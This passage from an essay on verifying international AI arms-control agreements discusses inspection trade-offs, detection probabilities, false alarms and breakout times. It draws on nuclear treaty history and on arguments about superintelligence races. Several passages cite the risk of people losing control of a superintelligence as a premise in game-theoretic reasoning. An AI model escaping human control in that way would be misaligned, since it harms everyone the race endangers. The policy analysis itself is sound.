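Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientists whose work Daley draws on, explain differences like these with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. If the two look alike, monitors have to inspect more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, a close inspection also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

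| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: satellites could check the limits | Warships: states relied on intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology and anti-satellite weapons: agreements had no real verification, or talks failed |

A technology's place in this table can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Both countries used the same rockets for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States asked for inspections on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

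In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right corner of the table, which they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They also reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector examining a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms and training data, which could matter to the whole economy and much of the military.

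A large AI cluster only partly fits Vaynman and Volpe's description, because the building is easier to recognise than the work inside it. An agreement could make forbidden training stand out by requiring developers to keep chips for training and chips for serving customers at separate sites. Any large training run at a site for serving customers would then be suspicious in itself. Vaynman and Volpe suggest similar measures for military AI, such as distinct hardware and isolated networks, and point out that missiles and space rockets also became distinct through deliberate choices.

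No such measure would help with a small team, whose ten H100s look like anyone else's. A thorough search for the team would also expose the private files of everyone who owns similar machines.

### What inspections give away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because of a trade-off between openness and security. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit the information in a war.

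Iraq is one example. Governments had overlooked its nuclear programme before 1991. Iraq then ended its banned programmes, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war, fought partly over weapons that did not exist.

Coe and Vaynman also built a mathematical model of a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to try to arm, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival notices it with probability τ. Leaving out a factor for how much states discount the future, an agreement can hold if

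[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two states together gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the rival can offer the first state as a reward for complying, which the first state loses if the rival catches it cheating. G is what the first state would gain from becoming armed, compared with its position if the agreement broke down. The table uses invented values to show how much detection an agreement needs when λ is 10 per cent and k is 1.

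| Gain from cheating successfully (G) | Joint gain from the agreement (S) | Lowest chance of detection that works (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 94% |
| 300 | 20 | No chance is high enough |
| 300 | 100 | 21% |

In the third row, even perfect monitoring would not stop the cheating, because the attempt might succeed before the rival could respond. An AI that gave its owner lasting military supremacy would make G very large. But if a race to build such an AI could end in war or in people losing control of it, S would be very large too, as in the last row. The certainty an agreement needs therefore depends on both how much governments think the winner would gain and how dangerous they think the race is.

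Inspections can raise τ, but they may also give the rival an advantage it is tempted to use. Daley points out that monitors at an AI datacentre could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the systems collected. The sealed computers in Cankaya's scheme are an attempt at this. Daley calls it conjecture whether any such system could withstand a hostile state.

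Better analysis could make agreement harder. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and study them years later with stronger AI. A government that fears this will share less, so the other side will be less certain and more likely to demand further access.

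### Three inspections or seven

A dispute between Moscow and Washington over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year kept underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

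Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. If instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three at random would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have had a 14 per cent chance. Seismologists could have improved the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could not say whether 6 or 14 per cent was enough to protect the country.

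Opponents of a complete test ban also raised a real technical problem, which was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, says opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity secretly. He expects similar arguments about AI, with some people treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that no agreement can work. He suggests that both sides test the methods together before their positions harden, and publish how uncertain the results are. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

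Politics also explains much of how strict past treaties were. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues gave the verification in each of 31 arms agreements a score out of 100, using weights they chose themselves. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. Treaties on the most dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than treaties on less dangerous ones. They found the strictest rules mainly where two rivals were equally interested in demanding them and equally able to do so. An agreement between the United States and China might meet that condition, but a treaty with a hundred members probably would not.

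The parties could also tolerate more uncertainty if the agreement restricted them less. Daley considers one that sets no limit on AI and only requires each side to declare large training runs in advance. Failing to detect one undeclared run would then matter less, because the side that missed it would still be developing its own AI. But a state that expected to gain a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

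### Combining methods and checking alarms

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. Suppose monitors use satellite images, chip accounts, network taps, informers and spies, and each has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a given project in a year. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Over two years it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

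If whatever defeats one method also defeats the others, the five together are no better than one, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent a year and at most 36 per cent over two years. A state that builds its datacentre inside a mountain, generates its own electricity and lets nobody leave could weaken most of the five at once. The methods' weaknesses probably overlap only in part, so an agreement gains more from adding a sixth method that works differently than from improving one it already has.

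Using more verification methods also produces more false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. Suppose monitors check 1,000 datacentres, of which 10 are breaking the rules, with a test that detects 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. The test will flag 9 violators and about 50 compliant sites, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites will be breaking the rules.

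That is far too unreliable to justify sanctions, let alone an attack, but it may be reliable enough to justify a visit. If monitors gave every flagged site a second, independent test of the same quality, about 8 violators and 2 or 3 honest sites would fail both. About 77 per cent of the sites that failed both would be violators, but the two tests would miss about 2 of the 10 violators.

Follow-up inspections depend on somebody asking for them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that states have tended not to demand them when the suspected state is friendly with a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would suit a monitoring system whose alarms are usually false, since an automatic inspection would carry less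 suggestion of guilt.

The same test is almost useless against small teams because violators are much rarer. If a million offices had suitable computers and 10 of them hid a forbidden project, the test would flag 9 of those 10 and about 50,000 innocent offices. A second test would still leave about 2,500 innocent offices under suspicion.

### Finding the project before it succeeds

A good chance of detecting a violation over ten years is not much help if the violator needs only one year to succeed. The next table gives the chance of finding a project before its breakout time ends, assuming that the annual chance of detection stays constant. The last row is for a small team, with five independent detection methods that each have a 1 per cent chance a year of finding it.

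| Chance of detection each year | Breakout in 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (five independent methods) | 24% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 20% (all five fail together) | 5% | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| 5% (small team) | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

These figures make monitoring look more effective than it is, because they count a project found on the last day as a success. Inspectors need time to confirm an alarm, and governments need time to decide what to do. If that takes six months, monitors have to find a project with a one-year breakout time in its first six months. Even with five independent methods, the chance of that is 43 per cent. Daley therefore wants continuous records from the chips, a fast procedure for challenging a suspect and penalties agreed in advance.

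The parties can also lengthen the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock, so that making enough material for one bomb would have taken about a year instead of two or three months. Limiting the number of hidden chips would similarly lengthen the breakout time for AI.

How long an AI breakout takes depends on whether the violator already knows the method. A state with a large stock of hidden chips could repeat a known training run within weeks, leaving almost no time to find and stop the run. The AI Futures Project estimates that the same state would need more than a decade to develop a superhuman AI, because it would still have most of the research to do. Monitors would then have years to find the chips or the researchers, but they would lose that time if somebody published the method or leaked a finished model.

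Iraq's programme shows that time alone does not guarantee detection. If other states had had a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering the programme's full size, Iraq would have had only an 11 per cent chance of keeping it hidden for ten years. Either Iraq was lucky or the yearly chance of discovery was lower than 20 per cent.

### Whether AI suits arms control at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the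 equipment. According to a note in the article, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

Their political argument is that an agreement would bind only one side. American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while China's leaders would sign and then cheat. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They would rather keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools away from China while the United States develops AI as fast as possible.

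The email example is a good argument against limiting how people use AI, but a much weaker one against limiting training, which needs a great many chips for months. Dodge and Hochberg want to control those chips, although they concede that some get past present export controls. If officials could track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use much of the same information to verify a treaty.

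The Versailles example is also more about enforcement than detection, since other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty and chose not to act. The concern that China would find it easier to cheat is more serious, because a free press and independent courts make secrets harder to keep in America. Negotiators would need verification methods that work in China without relying on either.

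Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the best answer to the claim that AI is too widespread to control. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they would limit only projects to build superintelligence. With present methods, such a project needs the largest datacentres, so it should be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. The economy cannot depend on a superintelligence that nobody has built, and states could protect many of their secrets by keeping the training chips away from military chips.

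A superintelligence project would stand out if an agreement had already banned other large training runs or moved them to separate sites. Without such a rule, as in 2026, it could look like the next commercial model. The largest datacentres now do many kinds of work, and OpenAI was able to move chips from one model to another within a week.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because racing would endanger the state that raced. They compare the choice to a game in which each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument implies that it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine.

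Another of their examples requires much more certainty. A state expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Monitoring would change its decision only by bringing the 20 per cent below 10, so that the state was more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. The two examples differ mainly in how dangerous the state thinks its own project is. If its leaders were certain that they could control a superintelligence, they might race even if they fully trusted their rival.

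Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far less compute. They also assume, in their reasoning about restraint, a government that wants its country to survive. A private group may have different aims and would not expect a rival to hold back in return.
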